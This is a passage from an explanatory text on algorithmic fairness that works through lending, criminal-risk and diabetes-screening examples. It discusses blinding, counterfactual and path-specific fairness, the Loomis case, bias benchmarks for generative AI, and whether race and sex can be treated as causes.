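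These estimates depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully test. For each proxy, the average difference between two groups is

observed difference = λ × D + b

where D is the true difference in health, λ is how strongly the proxy responds to health, and b is the proxy's own bias between the groups. The model can learn λ from the way proxies vary together within a group. But eight proxies give eight equations, and there are nine unknowns: eight biases and D.

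Suppose there are three proxies of illness, each with λ = 1, and one group scores higher on them by 3, 3 and 1 points. That group could be sicker by 3 points, with the third proxy understating its illness by 2. It could also be sicker by 5 points, with the proxies understating its illness by 2, 2 and 4. Both explanations fit the scores exactly. The first is simpler, but we would expect the second if the group's members saw doctors less often, because they would then have fewer diagnoses, fewer tests and lower costs. To choose between the explanations, a researcher has to assume that at least one proxy is unbiased, or know the size of its bias from another source.

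In the health data, Boeschoten and colleagues repeated their test for the other proxies and found a statistically detectable effect of race on all eight. Because the eight biases and D are all unknown, each of these estimates relies on the assumption that some of the other proxies are unbiased, but the results suggest that none of them is.

The model also assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once a patient's true health is known, one proxy gives no further information about another. That is hard to accept here because avoidable costs are part of total costs, and a visit to a doctor can produce both a bill and a diagnosis. The model's estimate of health would then partly reflect contact with doctors. The model further assumes straight-line relationships and normally distributed errors. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) treats the straight-line assumption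 as often unrealistic, though researchers can make it more plausible by choosing carefully what data to collect.

Combining several measures is most useful when their errors have different causes. For health, a researcher could add a home visit or a survey that does not depend on whether someone has seen a doctor. For crime, combining arrests, charges and convictions would help little, because all three usually begin with a police officer deciding to act. Adding victim surveys and self-reports would help more, but the researcher would still have to assume how large their biases are before calculating how much the groups really differ.

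## What if group membership is tied to features that affect the outcome?

Even if a bank records every feature and every outcome exactly, it may refuse far more people from one group than from another, because the groups differ in things that affect whether people repay. How much better data would help depends on why group membership predicts repayment. Consider two cases, in which an arrow means that one thing affects the next:

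- *The savings case*: group membership → savings → repayment
- *The factory case*: group membership ← home region → employer → repayment

In the savings case, members of one group have had less chance to save, perhaps because their families earned less, and people without savings are more likely to miss payments when they fall ill or lose work. In the factory case, group membership has no effect on repayment. People who grow up in a certain region tend to belong to group B, say a religious minority, and to work at a factory that is about to close. The factory's workers will struggle to repay whatever their religion. If the bank has not recorded where people work, membership predicts repayment only because members of group B are more likely to work at the factory.

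### Recording the missing cause

Suppose that 40 percent of the factory's workers would repay a loan, compared with 80 percent of everyone else. The factory employs 10 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, so 76 percent of A and 64 percent of B would repay. A bank that knows only people's group, and lends to anyone with at least a 70 percent chance of repaying, will lend to everyone in A and nobody in B. Six in ten members of B do not work at the factory and are as likely to repay as the members of A who don't work there, but the bank refuses them because of their group.

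The bank can fix this by recording each applicant's employer. Group membership then adds no information, and the bank lends to everyone who doesn't work at the factory. It now approves 90 percent of A and 60 percent of B. The approval rates still differ because a larger share of B works at the factory, but the bank no longer judges anyone by religion. Better data can therefore make group membership uninformative without making the groups' results equal.

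### Accurate data and unequal refusals

In the savings case the bank already knows the cause. Suppose that people with savings repay 80 percent of the time and others 50 percent, and that 70 percent of A but only 40 percent of B have savings. A bank with the same 70 percent standard lends only to savers. For 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with savings, all approved | 700 | 400 |
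| Of these, would repay | 560 | 320 |
| People without savings, all refused | 300 | 600 |
| Of these, would repay | 150 | 300 |
| Base rate of repayment | 71% | 62% |
| Approved people who repay | 80% | 80% |
| Wrongly refused, as a share of all who would repay | 21% | 48% |

The bank refuses nearly half of the people in B who would have repaid, and about a fifth of such people in A. Its data contain no errors. It has the right target, and its estimates are correct for savers and non-savers in both groups. It applies one standard to everyone, which generally produces unequal error rates when groups have different mixes of risk.

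More records would only confirm the 80 and 50 percent figures, but more features could help a good deal. Suppose the bank also learns who has always paid the rent on time, which splits the non-savers in each group into two equal halves that repay at 80 and 20 percent. The bank can now lend to the reliable half. The share of repayers it wrongly refuses falls to 4 percent in A and 10 percent in B, so both groups gain and the gap shrinks from 27 points to about 5. But the bank is still 2.3 times as likely to refuse a repayer from B as one from A, because the new feature helps the bank sort non-savers without changing how many each group has.

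If savings is the only feature the bank uses, it could equalize wrongful refusals by treating the groups differently. It could lend to 338 of the non-savers in B, of whom 169 would default, while refusing every non-saver in A. Or it could refuse 242 of the savers in A. Either policy may be defensible, but it would not correct an error in the data.

### Leaving out the group label

Many institutions try to make a model fair by withholding people's race or sex from it. Computer scientists call this *blinding* or fairness through unawareness. Blinding changes nothing in the savings case because the bank never used the group label.

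The bank could go further and ban any feature that acts as a proxy for the group. If it stops looking at savings, everyone has the same estimated chance of repaying, 66.5 percent, and a bank with a 70 percent standard lends to nobody. The 400 savers in B lose their loans along with the 700 in A. Deciding which features to ban is also hard. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that almost every commonly used feature is correlated with race or sex to some degree, and that employers may have good reason to use even strongly correlated ones, such as education. Legal definitions of a proxy tend to depend on whether someone intended the feature to replace race or sex, so they are little help when a model selected the feature automatically. Intent does matter in some cases, such as the literacy tests that American officials used until the 1960s to keep African Americans from voting without mentioning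 race.

Hiding group membership from an algorithm does more harm when it provides information that the other features lack. In many places, women reoffend less often than men of similar age, criminal history and substance use. The COMPAS scores in Broward County did not account for this difference, so a score of seven overstated women's risk. In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel revise the reoffending rates at that score to about 55 percent for women and 65 percent for men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and the gap was similar at other scores. A judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would hold women to a stricter standard than men. A court that took sex into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, with no loss of public safety.

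### *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant objected to the use of sex in COMPAS. He did not dispute that men reoffend more often on average, but argued that sentencing a defendant partly on the basis of his sex violates his right to due process, however accurate the statistics. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a tool that does not distinguish men from women will misclassify both, so using sex serves defendants as well as the justice system.

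The ruling is narrower than this reasoning suggests. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, finding the state's statistics insufficient to justify the difference. That case rested on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Loomis had made no equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court did not have to decide whether its own argument would survive one. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his sex. The judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

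The parties could not agree on how COMPAS used sex because its maker kept the method secret. Loomis believed that the tool counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the tool asked everyone the same questions and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. If the state was right, the court's appeal to accuracy is weaker than it seems, because the same score would mean different risks for men and women, which is the problem the court wanted to avoid. Women are on average less likely to reoffend, so a woman in the seventh decile among women will usually be a lower risk than a man in the seventh decile among men.

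### Race and diabetes

Diabetes is a better-measured outcome because doctors can detect it with a blood test. Testing takes time and money, so researchers have suggested offering it to people whose risk is above about 1.5 percent. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) uses data on about 18,000 American adults from a national health survey that included laboratory results. It compares a model that uses only age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, with one that also uses race and ethnicity.

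The race-blind model underestimated diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. About 2 percent of the Asian patients it scored at 1 percent risk had diabetes. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that a 1.5 percent threshold on the race-blind score corresponds to an actual risk of about 1 percent for white patients and 3 percent for Asian patients. Using one threshold for everyone therefore means different standards for different races, although a doctor who looks only at the scores would see one standard.

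*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes two imaginary patients whose risk is estimated without using race. An Asian patient aged 30 with a BMI of 21.5 has an estimated risk of 1.15 percent and does not get a test, although the rate among Asian patients with that score is close to 2 percent. A white patient aged 40 with a BMI of 20.5 has an estimated risk of 1.9 percent and gets a test, although the rate among similar white patients is 1.3 percent. In the paper's data, using a race-blind model would mean that nearly 14 percent of all Asian patients miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of all white patients get a test they could expect to leave them worse off.

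Unlike in the factory case, recording more causes of diabetes did not make race uninformative. Coots and colleagues added ten features, including waist size, family history of diabetes, income, health insurance and access to food, but the race-blind model was still wrong in the same directions. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the remaining differences probably reflect a mixture of environmental and genetic factors, and warn against reading them as an effect of race itself. Richer records might account for these differences, but a clinic has to choose a model before anyone has collected those records.

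Leaving out race harms patients less than the errors in the scores suggest. The models with and without race give the same advice to 84 percent of Asian, 93 percent of white, 96 percent of Hispanic and 97 percent of Black patients, because most people are far from the threshold. Patients whose advice changes are close to the threshold, where a test brings little expected benefit or loss. Coots and colleagues assume that detecting diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a test. The expected gain from testing someone with a 2 percent risk is then 0.02 × 70 − 1, or 0.4 times the cost of a test. If a test costs $100, that is $40. Averaged over everyone, the race-aware model is worth about $1.50 per person. It is worth about $8 for Asian patients and only a few cents for Black and Hispanic patients.

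A hospital could reasonably give up benefits of this size to avoid encouraging the belief that races differ by nature, or to keep patients' trust. But the benefits are larger when care is scarce. If a country could test only half its adults, the threshold would rise to about 6 percent, and a person near that threshold who was wrongly passed over would lose an expected benefit of about $320. Coots and colleagues estimate that the value of using race would then be about ten times as large for minorities.

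### When the target is a doctor's diagnosis

The case for including race also depends on measuring the outcome correctly. A hospital may have only a record of whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes, not a blood test. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict diagnosis from age, BMI and race, but it still underestimated the true risk of diabetes in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

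Suppose two people each have a 2 percent risk of diabetes, but doctors diagnose 80 percent of cases in the first person's group and 50 percent in the second's. Their chances of a recorded diagnosis are then 1.6 and 1.0 percent, and a model with access to the group label can learn this difference exactly. If the threshold for testing is 1.5 percent, the model will recommend a test for the first person but not for the second, whose group already has more missed cases. Using the group label therefore makes the model better at predicting diagnoses but leads to worse decisions about whom to test for diabetes.

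Someone with outside knowledge can correct the scores. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes a model that adjusts for uninsured people's difficulty getting diagnosed. The model predicted actual diabetes better than ordinary regressions, but the adjustment required information about the effect of insurance that diagnosis records cannot provide.

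### Asking what would have happened in the other group

A repayer in B who has no savings might complain that she would have had savings, and therefore a loan, if she had belonged to A. Neither a blind model nor one that uses the label addresses this complaint. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) turn this kind of complaint into a definition of fairness. They call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group.

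To apply this definition, an analyst changes the person's group in a causal diagram and follows the arrows to see what else changes. In the savings case, changing someone's group can change their savings and therefore the bank's decision, so lending only to savers is unfair. In the factory case, changing someone's religion would not change their employer, so the bank may use the employer in its decision. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* states the rule more strictly, calling a prediction counterfactually unfair if any variable it uses is sensitive to group membership.

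Some writers use the name "counterfactual fairness" for a much weaker test. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a loan process as fair if the decision would stay the same were the applicant's race or sex different and "all other attributes remain constant". If savings stay constant, the bank's rule passes, as does any other rule that ignores the group label. A bank that reports a counterfactually fair model may therefore have shown only that the model ignores that label.

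Even with the diagram settled, the records do not determine how many people the savings rule treats unfairly. If nobody in B would have lost savings by belonging to A, then 300 of B's 600 non-savers would have had savings in A, and the decision would change for 30 percent of the group. But life in A might also lead some people to save less. If a person's savings in one group were unrelated to her savings in the other, 420 non-savers would gain savings and 120 savers would lose them, so the decision would change for 54 percent. Both assumptions fit the bank's records, because the bank never sees the same person in both groups.

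This gap in the evidence has led to a dispute over whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt (2022) argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that a developer can easily modify an algorithm that satisfies demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that demographic parity concerns only the groups' rates, while counterfactual fairness concerns what would happen to each individual.

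Suppose a bank lends to the 40 percent of each group with the largest savings. If everyone would have the same savings rank in another group, no decision would change, and the rule is counterfactually fair. If people's ranks would change, the rule is unfair to many individuals, even though approval rates stay equal across groups. Silva notes that causal models can fit the same data, and even the same experiments, and still disagree about which predictors are counterfactually fair. This answers the claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equal approval rates, but it also means that a bank cannot prove from its records that its rule is counterfactually fair.

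Before applying the definition, the analyst must also choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes. For example, a member of B who had grown up in a family from A would differ from one who had changed group yesterday. Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to treat race as a separate cause at all.

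### Accepting some influences and rejecting others

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of group membership on a decision. *Path-specific fairness* rules out only the influences that someone has judged unacceptable. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, explain it with a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. In their diagram, race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores in two ways:

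- opportunities → preparation for college → test score
- opportunities → test score, for example through coaching for the test

A college might accept the influence of preparation on scores but not that of coaching. The analyst then works out what an applicant's score would have been if only the coaching had changed. The college satisfies the criterion if it would admit the same share of such applicants with the changed scores as with their actual scores.

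Another approach classifies features instead of paths. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) calls a feature *resolving* if the developer accepts it as a legitimate reason for groups to receive different decisions. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) explains that every path from group membership to the decision then counts as discrimination unless a resolving feature blocks it. Alternatively, the developer can name certain features as proxies and count only the paths through them as discrimination.

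The criteria give these verdicts on lending only to savers:

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Leave out the group label | Fair |
| Counterfactual fairness | Unfair |
| Path-specific fairness, influence through savings accepted | Fair |
| Path-specific fairness, influence through savings rejected | Unfair |
| Unresolved discrimination, savings not accepted as resolving | Unfair |
| Proxy discrimination, savings not named as a proxy | Fair |

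The last two verdicts differ only because of what the developer presumes about a feature that nobody has classified.

These criteria also give another reason to keep the label. Suppose a credit score reflects savings, which the bank accepts as a reason, but is also 20 points too low for every member of B, for reasons the bank rejects. The bank can add the 20 points back only if it knows who belongs to B. Otherwise it has to stop using the score and lose the acceptable information in it. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* proves that, for linear models, a model without the label generally cannot remove the unacceptable influence without also removing some of the acceptable influence.

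### A fair rule that turns into a lottery

In an admissions example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, a college that follows either counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness must admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their test scores. This is true even if the college objects only to the influence of coaching.

The savings case shows how this comes about. Assume again that nobody in B would lose savings by belonging to A, and that the bank can see only group and savings. Counterfactual fairness then requires the following:

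1. A saver in B would also have savings in A, so savers in both groups must have the same chance of a loan.
2. A non-saver in A would also lack savings in B, so non-savers in both groups must have the same chance.
3. Half of the non-savers in B would have savings in A, and the bank cannot tell which half. Each non-saver's chance must therefore be the average of a saver's chance and a non-saver's chance.

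A non-saver's chance can equal that average only if savers and non-savers have the same chance. The bank has to hold a lottery.

Suppose that it has money for 1,100 loans and chooses among three policies:

| Policy | Loans to A | Loans to B | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to all savers | 700 | 400 | 880 |
| Lottery | 550 | 550 | 732 |
| Lend to 500 savers in A, and to all savers and 200 non-savers in B | 500 | 600 | 820 |

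The last policy gives more loans to B than the lottery does, and borrowers repay more of its loans. Anyone who wants more of both will prefer it, however they weigh one against the other. Economists say the lottery is *Pareto dominated*.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every population, a policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is dominated in this way. "Almost every" means that a small random change to the population would remove any exception. They prove the same for some criteria that resemble equalized odds but concern what would happen if the college admitted each applicant. In their simulated admissions, the best policy under each criterion produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could have had without that criterion.

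The result is a serious objection to these criteria when an institution may use group membership openly, but a weaker one when it may not. The policy that beats the lottery lends to non-savers in B while refusing non-savers in A. If the bank has to treat people with the same savings alike, it can give B more loans than the lottery does only by favouring non-savers, and then fewer loans are repaid. So no policy that ignores group membership beats the lottery on both loans to B and repayment. The distinction matters in practice because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions, although they may consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life.

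The proof also covers only people who judge a policy by its results, such as the number of graduates and diversity. Someone may think it wrong for race to influence a decision in certain ways, even if preventing that influence leaves everyone worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that someone might hold this view on principle, but object that proponents of these criteria have often not explained the ethics behind them.

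The lottery result has exceptions too. If membership in A would add exactly $1,000 to the savings of everyone in B, the bank could require savings of $5,000 for people in A and $4,000 for people in B, and it would make the same decision about each person whichever group they belonged to. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. A college may also use features that race does not affect, but the results can be odd. If they added age to their example and assumed that race did not affect it, the college could admit people by age alone.

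### Who decides which influences are acceptable?

*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) argues that causal methods help explain why and how unfairness arises, while measures such as demographic parity do not. For example, if data showed that most of the difference in savings came from inheritance, a government trying to reduce that difference would know that raising wages would not be enough. But even a perfect measurement of inheritance's influence would not settle whether the bank may refuse people because they have no inheritance.

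One answer is that a feature is acceptable if it predicts what the institution needs to know. American courts have followed a similar rule in employment. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971 because the diploma had little to do with job performance. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the requirement would have been legal if a diploma had been necessary for the job. By this standard the bank may consider savings, since savers repay far more often.

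The rule that a feature may be used whenever it predicts the outcome is a moral position, and legislators do not always accept it. Men have more car accidents than women, so insurers in many American states charge men more. California, Massachusetts and several other states forbid this, and a state can do so even if the accident statistics are correct.

People also disagree after seeing the tradeoffs. In Boston, Black residents tend to live further from the main courthouse than white residents, so their rides to court cost more. People who miss a court date may go to jail, and a city can pay for rides to prevent this. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a similar city with equal numbers of Black and white residents due in court and $10,000 to spend. The most efficient policy brought 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30 percent of the rides. Giving them half the rides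 brought 710 more people to court. The simulation used exact distances, which were the only reason the cost of rides differed between the groups.

The researchers then asked 144 Americans to make a similar choice. Only 19 percent chose the policy that kept the most people out of jail. The most common choice was to give half the rides to Black residents, and many preferred to give them more than half. A city can use a survey like this to learn what its residents would accept. But the people who wanted equal shares and those who wanted the fewest people in jail had seen the same figures, so their disagreement did not come from having different data.

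## Can fairness, race and sex themselves be measured?

Anyone auditing a city's policy on rides to court would first have to decide what a fair distribution is and which residents count as Black. Both decisions are forms of measurement, and they can go wrong much as measurements of health or crime do.

### Fairness as a contested construct

Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as a construct, like a teacher's effectiveness. A measure such as equalized odds is an *operationalization* of fairness. It consists of an observable quantity that stands for fairness and the assumptions that link the two. But they call fairness *essentially contested*, because people understand it in several ways that depend on context and sometimes conflict. They argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are actually about what fairness is.

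Some disputes are about calculation. When Flores and colleagues complained that ProPublica had combined medium and high COMPAS scores, ProPublica could answer by recalculating the error rates with only high scores as flags. But no recalculation could settle whether to judge fairness by error rates or by predictive parity. Jacobs and Wallach argue that a court that prefers one of these is choosing which values to uphold, and that the mathematics hides this choice from the people it affects most. The principle of treating like cases alike does not help, because both sides can appeal to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. Two defendants may count as alike because neither will reoffend, or because both have the same score.

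Disagreement about how to measure fairness is only partly about values, because mathematics can show that a formula fits a complaint badly. Suppose the complaint against COMPAS is that courts hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. Unequal error rates are a poor measure of this, since a court that applies one threshold to exactly known risks can also produce them. If the complaint is instead that Black defendants who would not reoffend are wrongly flagged more often, the false positive rate measures this directly. Mathematics cannot settle which complaint matters.

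Jacobs and Wallach apply the same analysis to a debate that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues began in 2012. *Individual fairness* requires an institution to treat similar people similarly, and *group fairness* requires it to treat groups similarly. Suppose a college admits 30 percent of the applicants from each group, but admits one woman and rejects another with a nearly identical record. It has met a standard of group fairness but probably violated individual fairness. A group measure lacks content validity as a measure of individual fairness because it leaves out what happens to individuals. The two sides disagree about how much individual experiences should matter.

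Individual fairness also requires a measure of similarity, and people disagree about what that measure should be. One college applicant might have an average grade of 85 and private tutors, while another has an average of 80 and attended a school that had no mathematics teacher for a year. Whether they are similar depends on whether the college cares about what they have learned or what they could learn. Dwork and colleagues suggested using the best approximation of similarity that society agrees on. Jacobs and Wallach object that this understates the difficulty, because someone still has to state and test the assumptions behind the approximation.

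### Does disagreement rule out measurement?

According to Jacobs and Wallach, some social science traditions hold that researchers cannot validly measure a construct until people agree on what it means. Others require only that researchers state which understanding of the construct they are measuring, and Jacobs and Wallach take this approach.

The more plausible position is that a disputed concept can be measured. People disagree about what poverty is, but statisticians can still count the people who cannot afford enough food, or those with less than 60 percent of the median income. If everyone's income doubled while prices stayed the same, the first number would probably fall and the second would not change. Both numbers are useful to readers who know what each one measures.

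But stating an understanding of fairness does not justify it. A company can choose one that its product already satisfies, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that institutions may adopt a system without scrutiny once someone has labelled it "fair".

Some understandings of fairness also do not fit the usual formulas. Jacobs and Wallach cite the philosopher Richard Arneson, who distinguishes four understandings of equal opportunity. They think comparing rates between groups could capture at most one or two of them. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, start from structural theories of racism, which emphasise unequal power between groups rather than individual intentions. On their view, whether a hiring algorithm is racist depends on whether its use worsens or reduces racial inequality in society. An auditor could not learn this from the algorithm's error rates. A researcher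 could try to study it by following people's jobs and incomes for years after the decisions, but the employer's own records do not contain the evidence needed.

### Measuring unfairness in generative AI

Chatbots and other generative AI systems produce open-ended text or images, so there is often no yes-or-no prediction that could be right or wrong. Researchers have created many tests of whether the output is biased. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, argue that the designers of these tests often move straight from a vague aim, such as detecting stereotypes, to a numerical score. They recommend four steps, which they take from earlier work on measurement:

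1. *Contextualize*: state what to measure, in which outputs and for which population.
2. *Systematize*: define the concept explicitly and divide it into measurable parts.
3. *Operationalize*: write procedures for labelling and scoring the outputs.
4. *Apply*: use the procedures on a data set to obtain scores.

Their own proposal concerns the second step. A designer should first say what harm or benefit is at stake. The designer should then list the *morally arbitrary* factors, which should make no difference, such as race in most contexts, and the *morally decisive* factors, which justify different treatment, such as a person's needs. A system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive factors have the same chances of harm or benefit, whatever their arbitrary factors:

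F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here F is the distribution of the harm or benefit b, d stands for the decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two sets of arbitrary factors.

The same equation can express several of the measures used for risk tools. Suppose the harm is being flagged and race is morally arbitrary. If nothing is morally decisive, the equation requires demographic parity. If the decisive factor is whether someone will reoffend, it requires equalized odds. If the decisive factor is a person's estimated risk, a single threshold for everyone satisfies it. Designers can therefore use the equation to see which moral choice they face, but, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, they still have to make that choice themselves.

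Many *benchmarks* (standard sets of test items and scoring rules) leave such choices unstated. One benchmark for harmful stereotypes includes an item about whether an exchange student's preference for Norwegian salmon influences their choice of extracurricular activities. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues criticised this item in 2021, and Truong and colleagues add that it is hard to see what harm the item could detect. A model could do badly on such items without hurting anyone, or do well on them and still demean people in ordinary use.

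Truong and colleagues examined three widely used measures of stereotyping:

| Measure | Example of a task | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe yourself as a Black woman, or as a white woman | How many words set one group apart from a group treated as the norm |
| Counterfactual Sentiment Bias | Complete a sentence about a friend who is a baker, or an accountant | How much the two sets of answers differ in positive or negative tone |
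| Psycholinguistic Norms | Write about a day in the life of a janitor, or an office worker | The emotions that psychologists associate with the words used |

These scores are on different scales, and nothing indicates how to compare them or how large a difference must be to matter. Measures of tone can also miss patronising praise because its words are positive.

All three measures count every difference between groups as unfair, but a story about an exhausted janitor may reflect real working conditions rather than prejudice. Treating everyone the same can also be worse for some users. People who mention their ethnic background when asking where to live may want to hear about neighbourhoods with strong support networks for their community. Truong and colleagues cite research by Angelina Wang and others, who found that capable models often fail to identify when groups should receive different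 answers, a weakness that popular fairness benchmarks do not reveal.

The tools used to measure unfairness may be biased too. Researchers have found that tools for detecting offensive language flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other speech, because the tools ignored dialect and cultural context. Anyone who used such a tool to check a chatbot for unfairness would penalise the chatbot for writing in a minority dialect.

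Truong and colleagues recommend that designers repair existing benchmarks by defining the harm precisely, including more items about severe or common harms, stating their moral assumptions and checking those assumptions with the communities affected. This is sensible advice, but they only analysed three measures on paper and did not build a new benchmark, so we do not yet know how much better their approach would detect harm. Members of an affected community may also disagree about what is harmful.

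### Who belongs to which group?

Most audits also require data on each person's race or sex. Jacobs and Wallach describe these as contested constructs too, since their meaning varies between cultures and changes over time. Someone who designs an online form that offers only "male" and "female" has taken a position on gender before collecting any data. Jacobs and Wallach prefer people to report their own race and gender. When people cannot do so, auditors sometimes infer race and gender from other information, such as names or photographs, which Jacobs and Wallach think is likely to cause harm even if the auditors are careful.

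Wrong guesses about which group people belong to can also hide unfairness. Suppose two groups each include 1,000 people who will not reoffend, and a tool wrongly flags 40 percent of them in group A and 20 percent in group B. An auditor who mistakenly places a random fifth of each group in the other will calculate rates of 36 and 24 percent, so the 20-point gap will look like 12 points. Adding more records with equally inaccurate guesses would not correct this.

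An auditor who knew how often guesses about people's race were wrong could correct the figures. But that assumes each person has one correct racial category. One auditor may count someone with a Black and a white parent as Black, while another puts the same person in a separate category. The two may then report different gaps between racial groups without either being wrong.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

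A common test for discrimination is whether someone would have fared better "had their race and only their race been different" (*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, 2025). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that such questions often have no clear meaning.

They discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with few places for the number of applicants. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this with two causal paths:

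- sex → admission
- sex → choice of department → admission

Pearl treats the first path as intentional discrimination. To isolate it, a researcher might imagine that everyone applies to the same department and ask whether changing the sex on the applications would change who gets in. This assumes *modularity*, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others. Causal fairness criteria, including the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, use such diagrams.

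Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption because they think that some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. They call this relation *constitutive* rather than causal. When a thrown rock breaks a window, the throw causes the break and comes before it. Hydrogen does not cause water in this way, because it is part of water. A water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water and has different properties.

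Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is with religion. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass or doubt that the pope is infallible. But if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, Catholicism would be a different religion, and we could not assume that being Catholic would have the same effects. Similarly, they argue that part of being a woman in our society is that people associate mathematics with men and steer women towards other subjects. On their view, a researcher who imagines men and women applying to mathematics departments at equal rates has changed what sex means, and cannot claim to have measured the effect of sex alone.

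To show why the social meaning of sex matters morally, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine someone who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but it would not be like sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social significance. If a society discouraged people with attached earlobes from studying mathematics and treated them as less suited to it, rejecting them for their earlobes would resemble sex discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that these social patterns make discrimination by sex especially wrong, and that a diagram that separates sex from them leaves out the reason for concern.

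The same argument applies to race. Race would mean something else in a society where Black and white families had equal incomes and lived in similar neighbourhoods, so asking how it would affect people there may not tell us whether a decision in our own society is discriminatory. For the bank that lends only to people with savings, the argument implies that if having less chance to save is part of what it means to belong to group B, the bank cannot neatly separate refusing people for lack of savings from refusing them for their group.

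Some research treats race like a medical treatment given to otherwise identical people. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* argues that even if researchers could change a person's race in an experiment, they would still have to know what race consists of.

This argument has more force against imagined societies than against small experiments. If a researcher changes the sex on a thousand applications, sex still means what it did before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher could tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and observe the decision. They deny only that this would isolate the effect of being Catholic. They also leave open how to determine which features are constitutive. Without a method for this, two researchers can accept the same data but disagree about whether low savings are part of race or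 a result of racism.

### Changing the signal instead

Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, points out that in many experiments on discrimination, researchers change a signal through which race influences a decision, rather than anyone's race. For example, they may send employers job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. If employers respond differently, the name made a difference, and the researchers did not have to imagine an applicant of another race who had lived the same life.

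*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), the published version of the paper, presents this approach as compatible with the view that race is socially constructed. But Weinberger adds that whether something counts as a signal for race is partly a sociological and moral question. Suppose employers call back 10 percent of applicants whose names suggest a middle-class white person, 8 percent of those whose names suggest a poorer white person, and 7 percent of those with names common among Black people, whom the employers also assume to be poor. If assumptions about poverty are separate from race, race lowers the callback rate by one point, from 8 to 7 percent. If being presumed poor is part of how society treats people as Black, race lowers it by three points, from 10 to 7 percent.

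Weinberger and the critics therefore agree on more than it seems. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* does not call for an end to formal models. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, but argues that every such test depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers rarely state these theories. Weinberger would keep the usual causal tests and make judgements about race and fair treatment when deciding what counts as a signal.

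In *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023), the philosopher Fabian Beigang proposes comparing members of two groups after matching them on relevant features, which can remove conflicts between fairness measures. The court in the earlier example flagged everyone at 60 percent risk and nobody at 20 percent. Its false positive rates were 33 percent in group A and 11 percent in group B because the groups had different numbers of people at each level. If we match the 200 people at 60 percent risk in B with 200 such people in A, and the 500 people at 20 percent risk in A with 500 such people in B, the results are the same for both matched groups. The false positive rate is 17 percent, the false negative rate is 45 percent, and 60 percent of flags are correct.

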